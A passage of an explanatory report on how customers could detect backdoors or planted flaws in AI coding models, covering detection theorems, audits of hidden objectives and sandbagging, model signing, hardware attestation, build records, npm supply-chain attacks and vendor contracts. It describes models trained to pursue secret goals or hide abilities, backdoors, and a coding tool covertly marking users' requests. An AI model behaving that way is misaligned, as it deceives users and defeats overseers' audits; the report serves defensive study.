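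Two results from 2026 cover more realistic networks, but not language models, so neither backdoor would make a model write flawed code. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in trained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, whose design is related to that of language models. Under the sparse PCA assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the altered models from clean models with random noise added to their weights. The backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on one standard set of images. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Their result applies to deep networks whose first layer is random and never trained. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

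Together, these theorems rule out a scanner that can guarantee any given neural network is free of backdoors. They don't show that the backdoors people make in practice are undetectable. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples uses no cryptography, and Microsoft's scanner caught most of the models its designers had poisoned that way. A clean scan makes some backdoors less likely, but a capable provider could have used a method the scanner doesn't cover.

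How hard a backdoor is to find also depends on how the attacker plants it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can hide a secret rule in a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark each one as triggered or not. If the model can learn the rule from those labels, so can a defender who has as many labelled examples. In one experiment, the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers. The attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the attacker's models nor the defender's did better than chance.

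This helps defend against outsiders, but it doesn't make a backdoor easy to detect. The defender needs examples of prompts that contain the trigger, which a customer rarely has. A provider can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights or tampering with the randomness used in training, and Kaneko's proof doesn't cover either method.

### Auditing exercises

Researchers have also tested whether people can find a hidden behaviour when they have several methods and time to investigate. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, even where its scoring was mistaken. Four teams then looked for anything worrying in the model without knowing the goal.

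Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and studying its internal features. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters a lot, but four teams are too few to measure how much. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which helped more. The goal also affected many ordinary answers, whereas a backdoor with a narrow trigger might affect none of the answers an auditor sees. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this kind of auditing as feasible but labour-intensive.

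In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, and a second team with access to the weights tried to identify them. The second team could study the models' internal activity and retrain them, but still couldn't reliably tell which ones were hiding abilities. Retraining brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved honest models too, which could cause false alarms.

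*AuditBench* (2026) made such comparisons on a larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the model many varied prompts. This qualifies the lesson of Anthropic's exercise, because access to the weights helps only if the investigator has tools that make good use of it. Varied prompts, however, would be less useful against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

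None of these exercises measured the chance of finding a backdoor that plants flaws in code. The training data could be especially valuable for finding one, because an investigator who had all of it could search for examples of insecure code and see what their prompts had in common. But the provider would supply that data, and if it had planted the backdoor, it could leave those examples out.

### Customers of a closed service

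A bank that downloads an open-weight model can run Microsoft's scanner on it, or pay someone else to. A bank that uses a closed service can't run the scanner or study the model's activations, because both require the model's files. BAIT needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, and Shen and colleagues used it through OpenAI's API on three older models that they had poisoned. But many services don't reveal these probabilities, and BAIT is poorly suited to finding flawed code.

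The provider could let an independent auditor examine the weights on its own premises. Even if the auditor found nothing, the bank would still need proof that its requests went to the same weights, because the provider could show the auditor a clean model and send the bank's requests to a different one.

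## Records of where models and code came from

Provenance is a record of where a model or piece of code came from and what happened to it on the way. Proof that a bank's requests went to the audited weights would be one kind. The history of a single line of code involves several claims, and a valid record for one claim doesn't support the others.

| Claim | Kind of record | What a valid record proves |
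|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the model since its release | Signature on the model's files | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files |
| Certain data and training produced the weights | AI bill of materials | The publisher declared this data |
| | Replayable training log or proof of training | The steps that someone checked followed the declared method |
| Certain weights and a certain system prompt produced a response | Hardware attestation | A genuine chip ran known software, which reported those weights and that prompt |
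| Certain source code produced a software package | Signed build record | A particular build service reported that source |
| A certain model wrote a line of code | Tag in the project's history | Someone, or some tool, labelled the change that way |

### Signing a model

Model signing relies on hashes, because nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the main standard, which works in three steps:

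1. The publisher hashes every file that belongs to the model, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key.
3. The customer hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

The third step fails if anyone has altered a weight or a chat template since the model was signed. Version 1.0 of the signing tool came out in April 2025, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the signing standard, according to OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard.

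The customer has to know whose key it is checking. NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1, but the signature identifies NVIDIA, which published that copy, not Meta, which trained the model. NVIDIA also tells customers to download the certificate from the same service as the model. An intruder who controlled that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a careful customer would get the certificate from a separate source.

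The main weakness of signing is that a dishonest provider can sign a backdoored model. The signature is valid, and it protects the backdoor from alteration along with the rest of the model. Signing therefore protects customers from tampering by anyone who handles the model after its release, but not from the provider itself.

A signature also covers only the files that the publisher signed, not the compressed copies that most people run. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that whoever compresses a model can sign a backdoored copy as easily as a clean one. The customer can rule out a backdoor added during compression by repeating the compression and comparing the two files bit for bit. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of GGUF files on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression exactly.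 All left out details of the computer and software settings, which affect rounding.

The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four collections that disclosed more than most. The published information wasn't enough, but after working out two missing settings, they reproduced seven of the files exactly on one common type of processor and five on another. But even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during compression. If the original weights contain a backdoor, the compressed copy will probably contain it too.

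### Ingredient lists for models

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, as a food label lists ingredients. An AI bill of materials adds the model, its training data and the model it was fine-tuned from. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, and version 1.7 came out in October 2025. SPDX added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024, and version 3.0.1 came out that December.

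These lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a bank with complete lists can look up which of its models were trained on that dataset, or were built from a model that was. But the publisher writes the list and can leave poisoned data out. Signing the list proves only who made it.

Most publishers disclose very little about what their models were built from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, which are simpler than a full bill of materials. Only 7.1% named a training dataset, and 29.6% named the model they were based on. More than nine in ten of the models had no "likes", so many are probably abandoned experiments, and the models that companies use may have better records.

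### Repeating the training

If outsiders could repeat a training run exactly, they could check that the weights came from the declared data. This would largely answer the objection that a provider can sign a backdoored model.

Ordinary training isn't exactly repeatable, because computers round their results and different chips add numbers in different orders. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Over a long training run, such differences lead to different weights, so a mismatch between two runs doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

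In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved this by fixing the order of every calculation. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens and published the data, the code, a hash for each training step, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run this way would take too long, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps.

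The method made training about five times as expensive as a well-optimised ordinary run. At that ratio, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost about $500 million. The company would also have to publish its training data.

Checking only some of the steps leaves gaps. If auditors replay a random fraction *p* of the steps and a dishonest trainer has tampered with *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is approximately:

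`1 − (1 − p)^k`

Auditors who check 1% of the training steps have a 63% chance of catching a trainer who tampered with 100 steps, but only a 1% chance if the trainer tampered with one. One step may be enough for an attack. OPEN-1B's training took roughly 85,000 steps of 4.7 million tokens each, so the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used could easily fit into a single step, though they might not work as well when concentrated there.

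Even a complete audit shows only that the trainer used the declared data, which could still be poisoned. The audit also relies on Gensyn's proprietary library to make calculations repeatable. If that library secretly changed the training, a replay with the same library would reproduce the change, much as Thompson's compiler reproduced its own backdoor.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method with much less overhead that doesn't require the trainer to reveal its data to everyone. A program running alongside the training keeps a signed log with a compact fingerprint of the weights at each step, and it replays randomly chosen steps. For a model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19%. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the logging program, which runs on the trainer's own machines. That may be reasonable for researchers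 competing on a leaderboard, but it is a weak assumption for a provider or government determined to hide a backdoor.

### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a provider could use one to prove that it trained a model as declared while keeping the data and weights secret.

Proving every training step of a large model would take too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a modest image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 85,000 steps would take about two and a half years, and each step of a language model would take far longer. Proving fine-tuning is more realistic, because some methods change only a small add-on and leave the rest of the model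 fixed (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the trainer publishes fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights, along with a proof that connects them. But if the dataset is secret, its fingerprint doesn't show whether it contains poisoned examples.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by instead proving how well a model scored on an auditor's test. The provider first commits to its weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test questions only after this, so the provider can't adjust the model to suit them. The provider then proves the committed model's score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations for a 512-token text took 131 seconds.

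This would stop a provider from lying about a test score, but it wouldn't show how the provider trained the model, or whether the model has a backdoor that the test questions didn't trigger.

### Checking one response

Hardware attestation deals with a different claim, that a particular model and prompt produced a particular response. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program as it loads, then signs a statement containing the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.

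The program can extend the statement to cover the model. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the program hashes the weights once at start-up, then links each output to that hash, the inputs and the system prompt. This can work even if the weights are secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a service whose server code is public, so customers can trust the hash of the weights because they can read the code that calculated it.

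Suppose Alder Bank uses a service of this kind. An auditor has inspected the weights and the system prompt and published their hashes. The bank asks for the notes service and includes a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. Along with the code, the bank receives a signed statement such as this one, with shortened, made-up values:

```
server software   41c0...
weights           9f3a...
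system prompt     77be...
request           c210...
response          5d8e...
random number     8842...
```

The bank's computer then makes four checks:

1. The signature belongs to a genuine chip whose certificate the manufacturer hasn't withdrawn.
2. The hash of the server software matches the public code.
3. The hashes of the weights and the system prompt match the auditor's.
4. The remaining values match the request the bank sent, the response it received and its random number.

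If all four succeed, no router has rewritten the response. The provider also can't have shown the auditor a clean model and used a different one for the bank, or added a secret instruction for the bank's account.

The code can still lack the owner check. The statement would then show that the audited model wrote the flaw under the audited prompt, which narrows an investigation but doesn't reveal whether anyone planted it. The bank also still has to trust several parties:

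- the manufacturers of the processors, including any graphics processors that run the model
- the provider and its data centre, whose staff can physically reach the machines
- the people who wrote, reviewed and compiled the server software
- the auditor, who might have missed something or published the wrong hashes
- the company that trained the model, since no audit can rule out every backdoor
- the makers of the bank's coding tool and of the program that checks the statement

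Physical access is a serious problem because the provider, who is the suspect, often controls the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that requires attaching equipment to a server's memory. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. Attestation is therefore strong evidence that no dishonest router or remote intruder has interfered, but weaker evidence when the provider is willing to tamper with its own hardware.

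Customers of the largest services can't yet make these checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers attested responses through its API, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a feature. It estimates that providers could adapt existing technology to offer attested responses within two or three years if a regulator required it. A large customer could also ask for them in a contract.

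Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the chip. *Sable* (2026) describes such proofs for open-weight models. The customer must see every token the model received, including any system prompt, so a proof fails if the provider hides a prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to provide proofs for closed models while keeping their prompts secret. Its proofs would show that the provider used the prompt it had committed to, but not that the prompt was harmless. They would also pass if a small share of tokens broke the rules for choosing the next token. A limit on that share strict enough to expose a cheaper substitute model might still allow a planted flaw, because removing the owner check changes only a few tokens.

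A provider could reduce the work of checking by recording hashes of the model's intermediate calculations. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer picks one block of the model and recalculates it inside protected hardware, so the customer must again trust a chip.

### Build records and the Miasma attack

After a developer accepts a model's code, a build service usually turns it into a package that other people can install. SLSA is a widely used standard for recording this step. A signed SLSA record lists the service that built the package, the source code it used and the settings. Of the standard's three build levels, level 1 requires a record to exist, level 2 requires a hosted service to sign it, and level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys out of their reach. The current version, 1.2, adds a separate track for how the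 source code was written and reviewed, and a working draft adds tracks for dependencies and for the build service's components.

These records can expose a package that someone built from the wrong source, but not a flaw that a model wrote into the right source. The build service will copy that flaw into the package and sign an accurate record of the build. SLSA states that it does not address organisations that produce malicious software on purpose.

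In 2026, attackers also obtained valid records for malicious packages. On May 11 they compromised 84 releases from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers proposed a change to the project, and an automatic check ran their code. That code planted a malicious file in a store that the release process also used. When the next release began, the file stole a temporary credential and used it to publish the packages. The signed records correctly named TanStack's repository and its normal release process.

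The attack on Red Hat, which became public on June 1, was similar. Microsoft (2026) found malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm. The attackers called the campaign Miasma. The code ran as soon as someone installed a package, stole passwords and keys, and used them to infect other projects. The packages carried authentic provenance signatures because the attackers had published them through Red Hat's legitimate release process.

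Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that someone used a compromised GitHub account to add unauthorised code, and that Red Hat removed the affected versions. The bulletin doesn't mention provenance, so the evidence that the signatures were valid comes from Microsoft. Microsoft also calls the records that the malware created as it spread "forged", but the malware obtained them through Sigstore, a real signing service, so a simple check for a valid signature might have accepted them.

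Better build security would have helped in some of these cases. npm's built-in records meet only SLSA level 2, and the SLSA project argues that a level 3 build service would have blocked the method used against TanStack. Such a service might not have stopped an attacker who could add code to Red Hat's repository, because that code would have reached it as ordinary source. Requiring a second person to approve every change is more relevant to that case, and SLSA's new source track can record whether a project enforced this rule. Simple monitoring could also have helped, since both TanStack runs that published malicious packages ended with an error.

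Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more malicious versions with valid provenance in August, and Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) described another such package in September. A customer that trusted any package with valid provenance would have installed the malware in these attacks, although none of them involved a model planting flaws.

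### Tags on code that a model wrote

Developers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes with a short message, a date and an author's name. Some coding tools add a line to the message that names the model, as Claude Code does with its co-author line. The Linux kernel project asks contributors who use AI to add an "Assisted-by" line with the tool's name and the model version.

Tags help a company find affected code later, though they don't make the code safer. Suppose Alder Bank makes 100,000 changes a year, and researchers discover that a model version it used for six weeks planted flaws. Without tags, the bank would have to review all of the roughly 11,500 changes from those weeks. If 3,000 of them carry that version's tag, it can start with those. At half an hour per change, reviewing the tagged changes would take 1,500 hours, compared with 5,750 for all of them. The bank's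 version-control software shows which commit last changed each line, so the bank can then find the tagged code that is still in use.

Tags are easy to lose. Developers can turn them off or paste code from a chat window, which adds no tag. If one in ten of the model's changes had no tag, the bank would miss about 330 of them by searching only for tags. Reformatting a file can also make the version-control software attribute its lines to a later commit. A tag that names only the product is of little use when the provider has changed the model's weights several times under the same name.

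Records in commit messages are easy to fake because the messages are ordinary text. The Miasma malware made some of its commits under the name of GitHub's automation account, according to Microsoft. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes another of its commits, which had a false date in 2020 and a message about a change that the commit did not contain. A developer can sign a commit to prove who made it, but the signature doesn't show which model wrote the code. The coding tool may also record the wrong model if a router has secretly substituted another.

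A company can make its tags more reliable by having its own systems write them and by storing the model's original responses. Each tag could include the exact model version, the route the request took and a hash of the response. If the provider offered attestation, the company could also store the signed statement, which would link the code to particular weights and a particular system prompt. That link is exact only for code the developer left unchanged, so the company would need the original response to see which lines came from the model.

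## Auditing and regulating the vendor

A provider keeps most of the records a customer would use to check the provider's conduct. An independent auditor can compare those records with the provider's systems, and a contract or law can require the provider to give the auditor access.

### What an audit would have to examine

Alder Bank's auditor should begin by listing every person and program that can change the code the bank receives. Besides the team that trains the model, the list should include administrators with emergency access and the people who edit the system prompt, the response filters, the coding tool, and the rules that decide which server handles a request. It should also include the automatic programs that release new software, since the TanStack attackers published their malware through the project's own release process.

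The auditor should then check whether a second employee has to approve each change. This rule works well for system prompts, because the approver can read the new text. Nobody can read weights in the same way, so the approver can only check the training records and test results that come with them. A written rule also isn't enough, because someone can bypass it, as happened with xAI's review process when someone changed Grok's prompt. A good auditor would try to release a harmless change without approval and see whether the system blocks it.

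Two-person approval mainly protects against a lone rogue employee or an intruder with one stolen account. It does little if the company has decided to plant flaws, or if a government has ordered it to.

Auditors often check a sample of changes, which is a poor way to find one malicious change. If a provider makes 2,000 changes a year and the auditor picks 40 at random, the chance of picking the malicious one is 2%. Software can instead compare a log of every version that ran with the list of approved versions, and flag any that nobody approved. This works only if the people who make changes can't edit the log. The provider could send a hash of each entry to an outside party as soon as it writes the entry, which would expose later edits.

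The training records should show where the data came from, who added it, and which run produced which weights. The auditor can compare them with records of computing time to look for training runs the provider left out. This comparison would make a large run hard to hide, but Shankar made BadSeek in 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and nobody would notice that much missing time at a large AI company.

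Finally, the auditor has to confirm that customers are using the system under audit. One way is to pick working servers at random, without warning, and hash the weights they have loaded. Attestation could extend this check to every response.

### Differences in treatment between customers

An auditor inside the company can read its rules for handling some requests differently from others. A customer has to infer these rules from hundreds of test programs. Many of them have ordinary purposes, such as giving free accounts a cheaper model. The auditor should list every rule that depends on the account, the country or the subject of the request, and ask whether the affected customers know about it.

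A case from June 2026 shows why. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less useful for developing advanced AI models. The original system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, stated that this would "not be visible to the user", according to the developer Simon Willison, who quotes the passage (Willison (2026)). It named three possible methods:

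- changing the prompt
- adding "steering vectors", which shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction
- fine-tuning a small part of the model

Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them that it won't. Within days the company made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers receive a reason for a refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The company still restricts this work, partly because its terms forbid using Claude to build competing models and partly, it said, to protect the American lead in AI chips and software.

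The safeguard made the model less helpful, but nothing suggests that it made code insecure, so it was not a planted flaw. Still, a leading provider decided to weaken some answers without telling the people who received them, and it used two of the routes that a saboteur could use. Customers would have struggled to detect the change because it affected only about three in 10,000 requests. They learned of it because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now has a dated changelog that records the revision, which helps anyone who later needs to check what the company disclosed and when.

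### What existing standards cover

Vendors usually answer questions about security with a certificate or an auditor's report. Three documents come up most often, and they do different jobs.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accounting firm's assessment of a company's controls. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The vendor describes the system being assessed, so a report on its billing and chat services might not cover the servers that store the model's weights.

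ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that the organisation has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing risks, but it does not certify any particular model.

NIST SP 800-218A, published in 2024, adds advice on AI models to the US government's guidance on secure software development. It is the most relevant of the three to planted flaws because it covers poisoned data and tampering with weights. But it is a set of recommendations, and NIST does not certify that vendors follow them.

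| What the bank wants to know | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 42001 | NIST SP 800-218A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change prompts and weights? | Covered if the vendor includes those systems | Requires clear responsibilities | Recommends tight limits on access to weights |
| Did someone approve and log each change? | Tests a sample against the vendor's own rules | Asks for records of development and operation | Recommends tracking changes |
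| What went into training? | Usually outside the report | Asks for records of data and its origin | Recommends checking data for poisoning |
| Do some customers get different treatment? | Not a standard test | Only if the vendor's own assessment raises it | Not a standard test |
| Is the audited model the one in service? | Tests controls over a past period, not single responses | No technical proof | Recommends integrity checks, which API customers can't perform themselves |

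A provider could satisfy all three and still plant flaws, since none of them requires an auditor to attack the code that a model writes for different customers. They are still worth having, because weak access controls help intruders and rogue employees. The bank should read the system description in the SOC 2 report before relying on it. It can also pay an accounting firm to run extra checks that both sides agree on, such as matching every set of weights in service to an approval.

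### Useful contract terms

A contract can't make a flaw visible, but it can preserve the evidence that an investigator would need. Four terms matter most.

**Fixed versions.** The provider agrees to keep serving the same model until the bank accepts a new one. A product name isn't specific enough, so the contract should list a hash or version number for the weights, the system prompt, the filters and the coding tool. It should also cover the tool's remote settings, because these can change how even a fixed copy behaves. y-agent's *Transparency & Trust* describes how Claude Code downloads "feature flags", settings that can switch functions on or off without a new release.

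The bank might ask for 30 days' notice of any change to the model, so that it can repeat its paired-prompt tests before the new version writes any real code. Providers will want an exception for urgent security fixes, which is reasonable if they describe the fix soon afterwards. A contract can't guarantee notice of a change that a government has ordered the provider to keep secret.

For each request, the provider should log the full prompt, which model weights it used, and the response before and after filtering. Comparing the two versions of the response would show whether a filter added the flaw. The bank may not discover a flaw for a year or more, so keeping logs for only 30 days would be of little use. But many companies also want the provider to promise to delete their data quickly, which conflicts with keeping logs for longer. As a compromise, the provider could keep only hashes of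 the records while the bank stores the full records.

**Audit rights.** The bank's auditor should be able to use the bank's own records to choose which requests to investigate, and to visit the provider at short notice after a suspicious finding. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to include rights of access, inspection and audit in contracts for technology that supports their critical functions. A small software company has no such law to rely on and will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms.

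The bank could add a fifth term that forbids the provider to vary the quality or security of its code by customer, except in ways it has disclosed. A secret difference in treatment would then be a breach of contract, even if nobody could prove an intent to sabotage. The same terms should apply to any router or reseller between the bank and the provider, or the bank will have good records of only part of the path.

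### What a published system prompt is worth

Publishing a system prompt is useful even though customers can't confirm that the model received that prompt. Outsiders can check it for bad instructions and compare versions. Publication also commits the provider to a public statement that a leaked log or a later audit could prove false.

What vendors disclose about their models is often incomplete. In August 2025, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying a system prompt. The model answered correctly, so he concluded that the API had added a hidden prompt containing the date, and that its instructions seemed to outrank the customer's. He found nothing harmful, but he asked OpenAI to document the prompt because he would be much more comfortable knowing exactly what it contained.

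A prompt also has parts that change with each request, such as the date, the folder and the customer's account details. A provider that publishes only the fixed text leaves out the parts that could most easily be used to single out a customer, so it would also need to publish the rules for filling them in. Those details mattered in a July 2026 dispute over Claude Code that centered on an apostrophe.

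### The Claude Code dispute

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but many developers there reach them through resellers and other intermediaries. The company has accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese firms of using Claude's answers without permission to train their own models, a practice called distillation.

A Reddit user first reported that Claude Code was secretly checking for such users, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. On June 30, 2026, a developer published the function itself, taken from a copy of version 2.1.196 that carried Anthropic's digital signature (Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*). It worked in three steps:

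1. The tool checked whether the user had replaced Anthropic's API address with another one, as people do when they use a router. If not, the function stopped.
2. Otherwise it checked whether the computer was set to the Shanghai or Urumqi time zone. It also compared the address with a disguised list of domains and of keywords such as "deepseek".
3. It recorded the results in the line of the system prompt that gives the date. A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes, and the address checks selected one of four apostrophes that look almost identical.

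Four possible apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, enough to record three yes-or-no answers. The list had roughly 147 domains, by Agentpedia's count. One entry was "cn", so any address ending in ".cn" matched.

On July 8, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code that it said posed a serious danger. The warning, whose Chinese text appears in 大河网's *风险提示！AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全后门隐患* (2026), said a built-in monitoring mechanism could send a user's region, identity markers and other sensitive information to a remote server without consent. It advised users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall the tool or upgrade, and to control which outside servers their development tools could contact.

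Anthropic had already acknowledged the function. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote on X that it was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove it. After the Chinese warning, the company told AFP that the mechanism checked the time zone and whether a request went through a domain linked to an unsupported region or a "known problematic entity" (AFP, *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool*, 2026). It also said that people in China were never supposed to be using the product (Chow, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*, 2026).

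The two sides largely agree that the tool collected information about some users and sent it without telling them. Because the tool was on their own computers, outsiders could confirm this and also that it did not do this to people who connected directly to Anthropic. The release notes for the first affected version did not mention the data collection.

The Chinese notice's claim about "identity markers", a term it does not define, is harder to support. The hidden marks described a time zone and a router's address, not a person. The code that Thereallo printed also adds the user's email address to the prompt when it is available, but as a separate item in plain text. "Identity markers" may refer to the email address or to something else.

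"Backdoor" is also a poor description, because the function gave nobody a way into the user's computer. It affected the tool's own behaviour rather than the code that Claude wrote, and it was neither a model backdoor nor a planted flaw as this report uses those terms. Thereallo called it "not a malicious feature" but argued that a tool with access to a developer's files should have reported the information openly.

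Nobody outside Anthropic could check what its servers did with the marks, how long it kept them, or whether it treated marked users differently. Malwarebytes noted that the company had not published a detailed account of the function. Even the start date is uncertain, because Shihipar said March but the first affected version came out on April 2.

Ordinary records would not have revealed the marks. Claude Code saves its conversations on the user's computer, but Zechner (2025) found that these files leave out the system prompt, and he had to capture the tool's network traffic to read it. Even then, a reader would have seen a normal sentence about the date. Anthropic could also have done some of this sorting on its own servers, where no customer would have found it, so an audit would have to cover both the user's computer and those servers.

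### American limits on Chinese models

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. It also restricts contractors from using that AI on defence contracts, and it allows exceptions for purposes such as research. Texas, New York and Virginia had barred DeepSeek from state government devices earlier in 2025. These rules restrict the use of a model but don't help anyone find code it has already written, which is why tags in a project's history matter.

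Congress has also opened an inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models. Some may not know they are using one. In a webinar on Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, a speaker recalled a venture capitalist who said his firm didn't use Chinese models for software development because it used Kimi, apparently unaware that Kimi is a Chinese model. A product can also contain a fine-tuned Chinese model under an American name, so a contractor would have to ask each supplier what its model was built from.

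The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests models for the government. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the center to look for security weaknesses in AI from rival countries, including possible backdoors. In the center's evaluation of DeepSeek that year, agents running DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as those running leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider, an attack called prompt injection. That is a good reason to be careful with agents running DeepSeek's models, but the result doesn't show whether DeepSeek itself planted anything.

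The US government has also restricted an American AI company because of a dispute over terms of use. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limited its use by military agencies and defence contractors. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Wong, 2026). Anthropic said the government had never before publicly applied the label to an American company. In June the case was heading for federal court. A customer who saw only the label could easily have mistaken it for a finding about the security of Claude's code.

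### European duties

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, wherever they come from. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model through the API or with deeper access that includes source code. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

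The Commission could use these powers to answer several of the questions on the auditor's list, and a provider can't refuse the Commission as easily as it can refuse a bank. The duties that these powers enforce are less specific. Providers must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training content, and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against intruders. No rule sets a maximum flaw rate for generated code or requires a test of whether different customers get equally secure code.

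The act also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way computers can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says Claude models launched in the EU from August 2 will support this. Like the altered apostrophes, such marks can be invisible to a reader, but Anthropic has announced these. They may help show that a model wrote a passage, but not whether the passage is safe.

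The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. Suppose a company sells a password manager whose reset function, written by a model, generates predictable codes, and attackers are exploiting them. Since September 11, 2026, the company has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From December 11, 2027, it must also design its products securely, check the outside components it uses, and keep a software bill of materials.

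The company that sells the password manager has these duties even if the model provider planted the flaw. This gives software companies a reason to test generated code and to demand better contract terms. The act does much less for software that a bank writes for its own use, because the bank isn't selling it.

### Bans by country or the same tests for everyone

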